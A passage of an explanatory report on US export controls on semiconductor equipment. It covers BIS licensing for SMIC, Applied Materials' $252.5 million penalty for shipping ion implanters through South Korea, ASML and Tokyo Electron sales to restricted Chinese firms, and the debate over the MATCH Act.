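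| Approved, leaving out pending and returned cases | 99% | 83% | 89% |

The choice of rate depends mainly on how to treat returned applications. BIS returns an application when a deficiency it cannot fix prevents processing. Foley Hoag notes that an applicant may also ask for its application back when it senses opposition. Some returns are therefore paperwork problems and others are effectively refusals, and BIS has not said how many applicants filed again. Because a returned application does not permit the seller to ship, the best guide is probably the rate that leaves out only pending cases. By that measure, each toolmaker got a licence about two times in three.

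That is well below the 91 per cent of the first months, but the drop does not prove that BIS became stricter, because the early figures cover every kind of supplier, including sellers of goods unlikely to worry any agency. All the rates also overstate how open the policy was, because exporters can read a listing's terms and tend not to apply for what BIS is likely to refuse.

The toolmakers' figures leave out the value of the licences and the type of equipment. A licence might cover a cheap spare part or a row of etching machines, and the second toolmaker usually put many SMIC affiliates on one application. The committee thought the approved items may have been for older chips and were very likely not tools for advanced production. It did not publish yearly totals, licence conditions or the amounts shipped. It also did not name either toolmaker, and they may not both be American, since ASML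 also applies to BIS for licences to send certain items to listed firms.

The committee found that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research together sold $786 million of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time of sale, 56 per cent less than in 2022. SMIC's share is unknown, but the total suggests a much smaller trade than the licence values imply. The figures do not separate licensed sales from sales that needed no licence, or from unlawful ones such as the shipments that BIS says Applied Materials sent SMIC through South Korea without the required licences.

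SMIC's suppliers had about as much success getting licences as suppliers to other listed Chinese firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) reports 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese firms from 2018 to 2023, of which the bureau approved 2,641, or 67 per cent. By value, it approved only 38 per cent, $335 billion out of $880 billion. Huawei distorts that total because the foreign direct product rule made its suppliers seek licences for huge volumes of foreign-made consumer goods.

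### Why license sales to a listed chipmaker?

BIS defended the policy by saying that the Entity List is a way to review trade and was never meant as an embargo. SMIC made most of its money from older chips for cars, household electronics and other civilian products. In late 2021, when the Defense Department's proposal was under discussion, a worldwide chip shortage was expected to cost carmakers more than $200 billion in sales that year. Refusing licences would have cut supplies of ordinary chips as well as any military ones. Licensing also required American sellers to tell the government what they planned to ship, which they would not have had to do for most of these tools without the listing.

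The commercial argument was that SMIC could buy elsewhere. Since 1969, Congress has required the government to consider whether foreign companies offer a comparable product before restricting an American one. If SMIC bought a comparable tool from Tokyo Electron instead, it would lose little and the American seller would have less money for research. Raimondo said in December 2021 that a US control was not effective if China could get the same equipment from an ally. The Select Committee later found that Tokyo Electron and ASML sold more to restricted Chinese firms while American sales fell. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove that their tools replaced American ones.

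This reasoning holds only if a tool licensed for older chips is used for older chips. McCaul (2024), by then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in a letter to BIS that nobody could check this. The rules on advanced chip factories had already put SMIC South under a presumption of denial, but BIS could still license the same machine for another SMIC plant. He wrote that this plant was joined to SMIC South by a wafer bridge, an enclosed link for moving wafers between buildings. SMIC could send advanced wafers across the bridge to the licensed tool for one step and bring them back for the next. The tool would stay at its licensed location, so an inspector who checked where it was would not detect the misuse.

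McCaul added that Chinese law lets the government compel a company to hand over equipment even if this breaks US rules, and that Chinese restrictions leave American companies and BIS almost no way to verify how SMIC uses its tools. He asked BIS to inspect all of SMIC's factories and suspend its existing licences if China refused.

The wafer bridge shows how diversion could happen, and a licence condition that no one can check offers little protection. SMIC's production of 7-nanometre chips for Huawei is weak evidence of a violation, although McCaul called it a "smoking gun". SMIC had bought American machines for years before the listing, and some foreign tools lay outside US jurisdiction, so it could have made advanced chips on lawfully acquired equipment. McCaul's letter does not identify a licensed tool that SMIC diverted. He was also wrong to say that the rest of SMIC faced "little to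 no restrictions", since American suppliers needed a licence for every sale and about a third of the two toolmakers' completed applications did not result in one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shared part of the concern. In *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), it listed an SMIC research company in Shanghai that had acquired or tried to acquire US tools or components, citing a risk that these would support advanced production at listed firms' factories.

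### The stricter policy of December 2024

BIS had begun treating SMIC more strictly before it changed the company's Entity List entry. By mid-2024 it said it was reviewing licence applications involving SMIC in line with its China-wide restrictions on advanced chip production. In practice, this gave the Defense Department much of what it had sought in 2021, at least for SMIC's advanced factories.

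On 2 December 2024 BIS replaced the "uniquely required" test with the general presumption of denial that still applies. According to Friedman and colleagues, the exception for 200-millimetre production covers only items that are for producing 200-millimetre wafers and are going to a 200-millimetre factory.

Wafer size is a much simpler test than the one it replaced, because an official can check what size of wafer a machine takes and a factory runs without guessing which node SMIC will use the machine for. Chipmakers produce advanced chips on 300-millimetre wafers and use 200-millimetre lines mainly for older products such as power chips and sensors. The test is also broader than the wording McCaul and Rubio had asked for. SMIC makes many mature chips, including 28-nanometre ones, on 300-millimetre wafers, so a tool for those lines now faces a presumption of denial even if it could never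 help make an advanced chip.

The published licence figures do not show how BIS has applied this policy, because the Select Committee's data end in December 2024, the month the policy changed. The first toolmaker still had 32 applications pending then, and those for 300-millimetre factories were probably subject to the new presumption.

A new review policy changes how BIS judges applications but does not in itself cancel licences already granted. Licences usually last four years, so one granted in mid-2024 would normally run until mid-2028 unless BIS revoked it, as it did with eight licences involving Huawei in early 2024. Some toolmakers may therefore still be able to ship lawfully to SMIC factories for which BIS would now probably refuse a new licence.

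## Applied Materials: shipments to SMIC through South Korea

A seller may lose its customer while it waits for an export licence. In late 2020, Applied Materials asked for licences to keep shipping ion implanters to SMIC. While the applications were pending, it moved the last stages of production to South Korea and began shipping the machines from there without licences, believing that US rules no longer covered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determined in an order of 11 February 2026 that the rules still applied. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, but 54 implanters had already gone to SMIC's factories.

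The Applied Materials case is the best-documented example of a listed chipmaker getting American tools through a third country. BIS obtained Applied's internal messages and published the date, value and destination of every shipment.

### The machines

An ion implanter embeds atoms of another element, called a dopant, in chosen parts of a silicon wafer. It turns a gas such as boron trifluoride into charged atoms, accelerates them in an electric field and fires them at the wafer. *Ion Implantation* explains that the voltage sets how deep the atoms go. A layer of resist shields the areas that should not change. A modern chip may need up to 60 implants, according to Applied Materials' *Tuning Materials for Device Optimization*. Factories use high-current machines for heavy doses and medium-current machines for lighter ones.

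Applied builds its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, at a plant run by Varian, a subsidiary it bought in 2011. Almost half the machines in this case were VIISta Tridents, a high-current model. Applied launched the Trident for 20-nanometre logic chips, slightly above today's US threshold for advanced chips (Applied Materials, 2012). A Varian executive claimed at the time that all the major foundries making such chips used it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AMAT's Critical Ion Silicon Chip Implantation Tool For 20nm Node*. All the implanters fell under code 3B991, so they needed a licence only because the buyer was SMIC.

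Until September 2020, the Gloucester plant built each implanter for SMIC as a set of three or four modules. The plant shipped the modules in several boxes, but SMIC bought them as one item, and the shipping papers listed SMIC as the customer and China as the destination. At SMIC's factory, the modules went into an enclosure that Applied sent from Singapore.

Applied Materials had supplied SMIC since SMIC's founding in 2000. Between 2016 and 2020, it sold SMIC 180 tools of all kinds for about $1.4 billion.

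### Moving the last steps to South Korea

Applied's trade compliance staff began planning in spring 2020, months before any restriction on SMIC. They thought the US government might soon limit sales to Chinese military end users and that SMIC might be among those affected. They planned a "dual-build" process in which Applied would start building a machine in Gloucester and its South Korean subsidiary would finish it. Until then, the subsidiary had mainly refurbished implanters at a single site.

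Applied made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later it received BIS's is-informed letter, which required a licence for 3B991 tools because of the risk that SMIC would divert them to military use. The next day a Varian managing director told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea.

From then on Applied pursued both routes. It applied for licences to ship implanters directly from Gloucester, and it spent the six months to March 2021 expanding the Korean site and a local contractor's premises. BIS reviewed licences for SMIC case by case and might well have approved the applications. But *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* (Freifeld, 2023) cites a March 2021 Reuters report that approvals for Applied and Lam Research were slow. In January 2021, with no decision yet, Applied's leaders promised SMIC's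 leaders that they would ship the Korean-built systems as soon as possible.

The details varied, but a dual-build machine generally went through these steps:

1. SMIC placed an order, and the Gloucester plant began building the modules.
2. Gloucester sent the part-built modules to South Korea, along with nearly all the parts needed to finish them, including power supplies, controllers and operating software. Some of these parts were foreign-made, but they too came from Gloucester's stock.
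3. Workers in South Korea fitted the parts and tested the modules. High-current machines had one module, called "facilities", that needed no work there and simply went into storage.
4. The Korean subsidiary shipped the modules to SMIC, where they went into the enclosure from Singapore as before.

Applied used this process only for SMIC. It continued to ship every other customer's implanters from Gloucester, Massachusetts, and was expanding that plant at the same time, so a lack of capacity there does not explain the move.

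The first machine, a Trident, left South Korea on 23 March 2021 for SMIC South, the SMIC company with the most advanced production line. Applied Materials had shipped another 53 implanters by early June 2022, almost one a week. The table uses the schedule in BIS's charging letter to group the machines by the SMIC company that received them. All six recipients were on the Entity List.

| SMIC company | Implanters | Value | Shipment dates |
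|---|---|---|---|
| SMNC (Beijing) | 29 | $63.3 million | April 2021 to April 2022 |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million | September 2021 to June 2022 |
| SMIC South | 8 | $19.5 million | March 2021 to April 2022 |
| SMIC Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million | May to October 2021 |
| SMIC Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million | October 2021 |
| SMIC Beijing | 1 | $1.4 million | June 2021 |
| **All** | **54** | **$118.5 million** | |

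BIS also charged Applied with two attempted shipments, one to SMNC in November 2020, when only the letter was in force, and one to SMIC Shenzhen in July 2022. The research firm Kharon noted that BIS has not explained why they failed. Including these attempts, estimated at $3.9 million each, the totals are 56 violations and about $126 million. In its press release, BIS (2026) gave $126 million as the value of the goods illegally shipped, but about $7.8 million of that was for the failed attempts. The complete machines were worth more than these totals because BIS did not count the parts from Singapore.

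### SMIC as a customer

Applied's internal documents describe a meeting between the two companies' leaders at which SMIC urged Applied to ship quickly because implanters were "the bottle neck for SMNC expansion". The licence requirement was probably delaying at least one of SMIC's projects. More than half of the implanters that Applied then shipped from South Korea without a licence went to SMNC, which presumably eased the shortage.

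Applied worried that SMIC would switch suppliers. In January 2021 a Varian managing director warned that several competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. Applied also believed that foreign companies could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC, and that a switch would be permanent. BIS did not name the competitors. Other implanter makers include Nissin Ion Equipment in Japan and Advanced Ion Beam Technology in Taiwan.

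These statements may be unreliable, because the managing director wanted colleagues to work faster and SMIC stood to gain from making its supplier nervous. They are also hard to reconcile, since implanters should not have stayed a bottleneck for long if competitors had suitable machines ready. One plausible explanation is that SMIC could have bought from a rival but preferred to wait for machines its engineers already knew, because a new model would have required adjusting the production process again. In that case, a refusal by BIS would have delayed SMIC and reduced performance somewhat, but would not have stopped the expansion.

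Between the listing and the end of 2023, Applied also requested hundreds of licences for shipments to SMIC and sent it other items that Applied understood to be outside US jurisdiction. It also kept supplying SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. BIS mentioned this trade but did not charge Applied over it. Because BIS gave no values, the 54 implanters may have been only a small part of what SMIC and its affiliates received from the company.

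### Why BIS treated the machines as American

Applied accepted that it could not avoid the licence requirement by shipping controlled American parts to SMIC from another country. But it argued that the work in South Korea turned those parts into a new, foreign-made machine. It also concluded that neither the de minimis rule nor a foreign direct product rule made such a machine subject to the EAR.

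Applied relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law, to show that the machines were foreign-made. Customs officials use the test to assign a country of origin to imported goods made in several countries, for example to decide which tariff applies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test*, the origin changes when work in a new country produces an article with a new name, character or use. The complexity of the work and the hours of labour can count. Applied put most weight on labour hours. Its software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block when a machine met the conditions on an internal checklist.

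BIS replied that this test is not in the EAR. Customs law and export controls also have different aims. Collmann Griffin, a former BIS official, told Kharon that tariffs traditionally protect domestic industry from imports and were not designed around national security. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that the same implanter could therefore count as South Korean under customs law and American under export controls.

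BIS based its own finding on where production began and where the parts came from. Applied started building each machine in Gloucester after SMIC had ordered it. It also shipped almost all the remaining parts from there, solely to finish SMIC's machines. Applied's lawyers said that a power supply, a cable and some minor parts may occasionally have reached the Korean site by other routes, but BIS did not think this changed the result. In its view, the workers in South Korea were completing an American machine, which therefore remained subject to the EAR.

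This is why BIS never calculated the implanters' share of US content. An exporter must establish an item's origin first, and the de minimis rule does not apply if the item is American. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* interprets BIS as suggesting that the implanters would also have failed the de minimis test, but BIS expressly said that the analysis was unnecessary.

The EAR define neither "US origin" nor "foreign made", and companies had widely used the customs test to fill the gap, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). BIS rejected that test without saying how much foreign content or work would be enough to make an item foreign made. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) raises harder cases, such as a company that exports a kit of parts and does all the assembly abroad, or one that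 has key foreign parts sent directly to the overseas plant. No court has tested BIS's reasoning, because Applied gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review when it settled.

Applied might also have lost under customs law. Fenwick notes that US customs officials generally doubt that assembly alone is a substantial transformation if the product already had its essential character.

Where a machine is manufactured still affects what SMIC can buy. SMIC is now a footnote 5 firm, according to Wiggin and Dana, so an American company could ship it 3B991 implanters genuinely manufactured in South Korea without a US licence, but would need one for machines built like those in this case.

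### A mistake or an evasion?

BIS found that Applied had developed the dual-build process under a misunderstanding of the rules and, as ArentFox Schiff observed, did not accuse the company of evasion. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) nevertheless refers to evidence of "active evasion".

Applied wanted to avoid needing a licence. It planned the process in anticipation of restrictions, sped it up when the letter came and used it for one customer. But a company can lawfully reorganise production so that a rule no longer applies to it, and BIS accepted that Applied believed it had done so. The pending licence applications show that Applied was open with BIS about wanting to sell these machines to SMIC, but also that it knew BIS had not yet agreed. Nothing in the order suggests that Applied asked BIS whether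 its theory was right before the first shipment left South Korea, nearly six months after the letter.

A company can face a civil penalty for an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that it broke the law wilfully. Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had been investigating Applied, which disclosed a subpoena in October 2022. Freifeld revealed the criminal inquiry a year later, citing a source who said it involved hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment, well above the figure BIS eventually gave.

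On the day of the settlement, Applied Materials (2026) announced that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had closed their inquiries without action. Freifeld and Ward reported that the Justice Department did not immediately respond to questions and the SEC declined to comment. Applied repeated the statement in *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a formal filing with the SEC, so it is very likely true. Neither agency has publicly explained why it closed its inquiry.

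### The penalty and the delay

The fine was $252,500,300, twice the value of the goods. BIS can fine a company up to that amount or $374,474 per violation, whichever is greater. At the flat rate, 56 violations would have cost about $21 million. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, and Griffin called this outcome rare. According to Supply Chain Dive, only Seagate has paid BIS more, $300 million in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei.

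Applied had estimated that losing SMIC's implanter business would cost it $112 million to $150 million in revenue a year, and that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year. The penalty equals roughly two years of the implanter revenue, or at most a quarter of the larger annual loss. The $1 billion estimate seems high given that SMIC spent a total of $1.4 billion on Applied's tools from 2016 to 2020, but it may include services and planned expansion.

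The fine was more than double the value of the 54 machines, so the shipments on their own lost money. Applied may still have profited overall if the shipments preserved enough other business with SMIC, but how much they preserved is unknown. The company could easily afford the fine. Applied Materials (2026) reported revenue of $24.0 billion for the nine months to 26 July 2026, or about $88 million a day, with 28 per cent of it from customers in China.

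BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it. If BIS activated the denial, Applied could not take part in any export from the United States that is subject to the EAR. About 90 per cent of its revenue came from overseas at the time of the violations, so a denial would hurt it far more than the fine. The suspension depends on Applied paying the fine and completing two internal audits of its equipment exports to China, covering 2026 and 2027. As ArentFox Schiff noted, it does not depend on avoiding new violations. Applied has paid the fine in full but must still complete the audits, and the last report is due by July 2028. BIS said the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company.

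The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last attempted shipment and almost five years after the first implanter left South Korea. SMIC was not a party to the case and paid nothing. BIS did not order Applied to recover or disable the machines.

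## ASML and Tokyo Electron: sales to listed firms from outside the United States

Applied Materials needed licences for SMIC's implanters because it had begun building them in Massachusetts. ASML and Tokyo Electron make most of their machines in the Netherlands and Japan, and they can usually sell to a listed firm without a licence from BIS. In 2024 the two companies sold a total of $4.2 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time, more than five times as much as Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research combined. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained the figures, did not accuse any of the five toolmakers of breaking the law.

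### How far US rules reach

A Dutch or Japanese machine below the 25 per cent de minimis threshold is generally outside the EAR. The direct product rules of December 2024 also exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments had issued country-wide controls after American diplomacy, according to the Select Committee. The rules still cover tools made in countries such as Malaysia and Israel, even if a Dutch or Japanese company owns the plant.

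BIS also keeps control over American parts. In 2023 and 2024 ASML filed several applications for US licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. The same applications named ASML's own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had not ruled on any of them when the committee reviewed them. BIS did not add SwaySure and SiEn to the Entity List until December 2024, so ASML presumably needed the licences under another rule, perhaps the one on factories that make advanced chips.

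When BIS had no jurisdiction over a sale, the US government tried to persuade the exporting country to stop it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a December 2026 opinion piece by Amuse on X, describes a case from President Trump's first term. A Chinese customer was waiting for an EUV machine that contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence then lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. China therefore lacks EUV machines because of a Dutch decision made under American pressure, not because any firm was listed.

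### What the Netherlands and Japan restrict

The Dutch and Japanese governments mainly control machines by type, for every buyer in China. In late 2023 the Dutch extended their restrictions from EUV to ASML's most advanced DUV immersion models, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. An immersion machine prints through a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it produce finer patterns than a "dry" machine. Japan has country-wide controls similar to the American ones. Its two lithography companies, Nikon and Canon, sell to China under a Japanese licensing system, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*.

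The two countries also restrict some tools for particular end users. For example, ASML can sell the NXT:1980i, an older immersion model, to much of China, but not freely to advanced logic factories such as SMIC South. The United States imposed that restriction first. In September 2024 ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over licensing for this model and the NXT:1970i because it had updated its own rules, as Amuse on X notes.

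Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has an equivalent of the Entity List. According to the Select Committee, no US ally restricts all tools and services for the firms that the US government has singled out. SMIC could therefore order a simple cleaning machine from Tokyo Electron unless Japan restricts that type of machine or the factory receiving it.

The gap with US controls is widest in servicing. The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, even models the companies may no longer sell there, ChinaTalk reports.

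### Who sold to restricted firms

The sales figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), which followed an eleven-month investigation. The committee asked the five toolmakers for data covering their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first months of 2025. All five cooperated, and the committee let each respond to the findings about it. The committee assumed the companies' numbers were accurate. It used fixed exchange rates throughout, so currency movements do not explain the growth.

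China's $38 billion of purchases in 2024 made up 39 per cent of the five companies' worldwide revenue. Some of the increase since 2022 came from late shipment of older orders. Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which let them fill Chinese orders backlogged from 2021 and 2022.

Only part of the $38 billion came from restricted firms. The committee counts firms as restricted if they are on the Entity List or the Pentagon and Treasury lists, or are known affiliates of those firms. The table shows sales to buyers that were already restricted at the time of the sale. The 2022 amounts are calculated from the changes the committee reported.

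| Seller | 2022 | 2024 | Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research | About $1.8 billion | $786 million | 1.5% |
| Tokyo Electron and ASML | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion | 9% |
| Of which Tokyo Electron | Not published | $1.23 billion | Not published |
| Of which ASML | Not published | $2.98 billion | Not published |

American sales fell by 56 per cent while Dutch and Japanese sales more than tripled, so the combined total grew by more than half, to $5.0 billion. Some of that growth reflects when firms were listed. The US added YMTC and PXW to the Entity List in December 2022, so the restricted category excludes nearly all their purchases from that year but includes later ones. A toolmaker that sold YMTC the same amount every year would therefore appear to have sharply increased its restricted sales.

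A general boom in Chinese orders also contributed. Restricted firms' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by half between 2022 and 2024. If sales to those firms more than tripled in the same period, the two companies' total Chinese revenue must have more than doubled.

#### Did foreign tools replace American ones?

The committee attributes the difference between the two groups to uneven controls. This is plausible for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with the American toolmakers. Its $1.23 billion of restricted sales in 2024 slightly exceeded the American decline of about $1 billion, so it could have taken over much of the lost business. How much it took over is unknown because the committee did not publish the types of tools sold or Tokyo Electron's 2022 figure.

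The same explanation does not work for most of ASML's sales, and ASML accounted for about 70 per cent of the Dutch and Japanese total. No American company makes a competing lithography machine, so most of what ASML sold SMIC and YMTC was equipment they could never have bought from the United States. Lithography machines were arguably worth more to them than substitutes for Lam's etching tools, because a chip factory cannot use its other machines without lithography.

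Purchases by PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker, are better evidence that a listing affects some sellers differently from others. Between 2022 and 2024, PXW was among the top 30 Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron, but not of any American toolmaker. SMIC's Beijing company and YMTC had been buying equipment for years and were top-30 customers of all five toolmakers.

The committee also counted sales to every firm that was restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the restriction. On this measure the American and foreign companies are nearly equal, as such firms provided 20 per cent of KLA's and Lam's combined worldwide revenue in 2024 and 19 per cent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. Firms that were already restricted at the time of sale provided 2 per cent for the two American companies and 9 per cent for the two foreign ones.

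The American companies were therefore just as willing to sell to these buyers before the US restrictions, but their sales were much smaller afterward. The comparison is imperfect because the buyers in the two counts differ. The wider count includes CXMT, for example, which was not on the Entity List, although the Pentagon put it on its 1260H list in January 2025. It also includes newer chipmakers to which Lam's business may have shifted as its sales to restricted firms declined.

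#### Weak points in the data

American companies' sales to restricted firms may have fallen by less than 56 per cent. Applied Materials counted sales to every firm restricted by November 2024, even sales made before the restriction. For most of 2022 it could still sell many tools to YMTC without a licence, so if its figures for that year include YMTC, the later fall looks steeper. The decline was also uneven, as Lam's sales to restricted firms jumped to 7.5 per cent of its worldwide revenue in 2023 before dropping to about 3 per cent in 2024.

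An endnote in the committee's report gives the American figure as 16 per cent growth over the two years, which contradicts the main text. The endnote probably mixes up the committee's two ways of counting restricted firms. In the main text, the dollar amounts and revenue shares (3.4 per cent in 2022, 1.5 per cent in 2024) together imply total revenue of about $52 billion a year for the three companies, so those numbers are at least consistent.

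None of the figures separates the Entity List from the other two lists, so they do not give the exact amount bought by firms on the Entity List. But SMIC, YMTC and PXW were all on it for at least part of the period.

The committee found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted firms in early 2025 were slightly below the annual rate for 2024 but still above the 2022 level. Sales fell even though the United States had just restricted several more of the two companies' large customers, which should have raised the figure. The committee thought that the companies might be adjusting to the new listings, postponing deliveries or permanently slowing this trade, but its data end too early to tell. ASML has since become less dependent on China as a whole. China provided 29.1 per cent of its net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026, according to *Netherlands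 Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

### The rush for DUV machines

The 2023 Dutch restrictions stopped Chinese chipmakers from buying the newest DUV machines, so they bought more of the older ones. Their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. Its share of dry machines rose from 36 to 64 per cent over the same two years.

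The permitted and forbidden models differ less than one might expect from the rules. The forbidden models can make 5-nanometre chips and in some cases 3-nanometre ones, although ASML told the committee that this would also require advanced deposition and etching tools and that the yield would probably not justify the cost. The NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre chips, again slowly and with many faulty ones. It is also a standard machine for 28-nanometre production, so a Chinese factory has an ordinary reason to order it.

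The buyers said the machines were for factories making older chips. The committee suspects some could end up in advanced production, which is a real risk because SMIC runs both kinds of factory. But the committee gave no example of a company moving an NXT:1980i in this way. The surge in orders is as consistent with chipmakers stockpiling a machine they expected to lose access to next as it is with diversion.

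Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number in late 2023, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times. VietTimes gives 343, all from ASML. The estimate probably covers only immersion machines. ASML sold 418 lithography systems worldwide in 2024, and 59 per cent of them, about 245, went to China, so a total that included dry machines would almost certainly be much higher. No public figure shows how many of the 340 or so machines belong to listed firms.

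### Keeping the machines running

Chinese chipmakers use DUV machines more heavily than the machines' designers intended. Making advanced chips without EUV requires repeated exposures, which wear the equipment faster. Each exposure must also line up with the last, and small errors add up across the layers. VietTimes argues that production lines could gradually stop if foreign suppliers no longer inspected the machines and replaced their parts.

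ASML can still do much of the service work for listed firms. It runs a repair centre in Beijing, one of seven highlighted in its 2024 annual report, and news reports from 2025 described a major upgrade there. Parts shipped from the Netherlands generally need no US licence. The US licence applications for SwaySure and SiEn therefore show only that ASML also wanted to use some items under US jurisdiction, not that the two factories went without service while BIS considered the applications.

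A Chinese chipmaker that already owns hundreds of DUV machines may care more about maintenance than about new orders. A servicing ban could reduce SMIC's current output, while an import ban would limit its expansion. It is uncertain how quickly output might fall, because Chinese engineers have experience with these machines and could repair some with parts from others.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions and would override their rules if they refused. It has changed several times since then. The original procedure, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has three main steps:

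1. US agencies begin negotiating with allies as soon as the bill becomes law. Within 60 days they must identify the equipment and the Chinese factories that it covers.
2. By day 150, they must either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls or give Congress a list of those that have not.
3. For the countries on that list, the agencies must extend US jurisdiction to the equipment, restrict the use of essential American components in it, or do both. They must also require licences for servicing at the covered factories and refuse them.

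The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. They could lift the controls on a country that later adopted its own. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would close both legal gaps that currently help ASML and Tokyo Electron. US rules could cover a foreign machine for a covered factory if it contained any controlled American content (the current rule requires more than 25 per cent) or a chip made with US technology. Allied countries would be exempt only as long as their own rules matched those of the US.

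The original bill covered all the factories of five companies: SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. The first three were already on the Entity List, so the main change for them would be that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers faced restrictions much like those on American ones, on ordinary tools and spare parts as well as lithography. Later drafts name slightly different companies. In April, according to Tom's Hardware, the sponsors dropped a type of etching tool from the country-wide ban, leaving only DUV immersion machines.

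The House and Senate versions also differ on when the United States must act. Under the Senate text, officials would impose controls only after finding that diplomacy had been exhausted and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House text, which passed the Foreign Affairs Committee by 36 votes to 8, sets a 240-day timetable and bars officials from using the waiver to accept weaker allied rules, according to Amuse on X.

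#### The case for it

Supporters of the bipartisan bill want to stop companies from buying equipment for an older factory and later moving it to an advanced one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), they would restrict whole companies and their affiliates rather than judging each factory separately. A country-wide ban on immersion machines goes further, because the seller would no longer need to know whether a buyer was telling the truth about which factory would use the machine.

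The bill's backers also say it would treat toolmakers equally. If Japan blocked the same sales that BIS refuses to license, American companies would not lose sales to a foreign rival, and a listing would have more effect.

The Select Committee argues that toolmakers could manage without China. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying in 2022 that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the factories elsewhere and ASML's outlook for 2030 would not change much. But ASML has since sold China far more machines, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

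#### The objections

According to Zhang, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. The Select Committee answers that Beijing has pursued its own lithography industry since at least 2015 and will continue to do so whatever the United States decides. Beijing's 2015 plan called for Chinese immersion machines by 2025, but by October 2025 no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable one.

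That answer deals with Beijing's ambition but not with whether chipmakers will use Chinese machines. The committee itself says new toolmakers need customers who will test their products and report faults. SMIC has little reason to disrupt a working line for an unproven Chinese machine while it can order an NXT:1980i. The committee also warns that controls on only a few types of tool let Chinese companies concentrate on replacing those few. The amended MATCH Act's country-wide ban has this weakness because it covers only immersion lithography.

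But replacements for lithography machines are also the hardest to produce. VietTimes estimates that China can make about five DUV machines a year. Dassen may be right that a ban would make Chinese machines good enough sooner, but Chinese chipmakers could still face several years with very few new machines of any kind.

A ban on servicing might help Chinese toolmakers more directly. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that ASML's existing machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data.

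The Dutch government objects above all to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands would not be dictated to. He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That warning seems too strong for the amended bill, which would still let ASML sell dry machines to Chinese companies the bill did not cover, though the firms it names are among ASML's largest customers.

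Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Omroep Brabant's *Na Tweede Kamer stuurt ook kabinet een brief over exportbeperkingen ASML*. American chipmakers also need ASML's machines. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use the company as leverage, but he ruled nothing out.

Other European governments have sided with the Netherlands. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. France's trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available but that France would not react impulsively. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that the bill could also hurt ASML's German suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker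 Trumpf.

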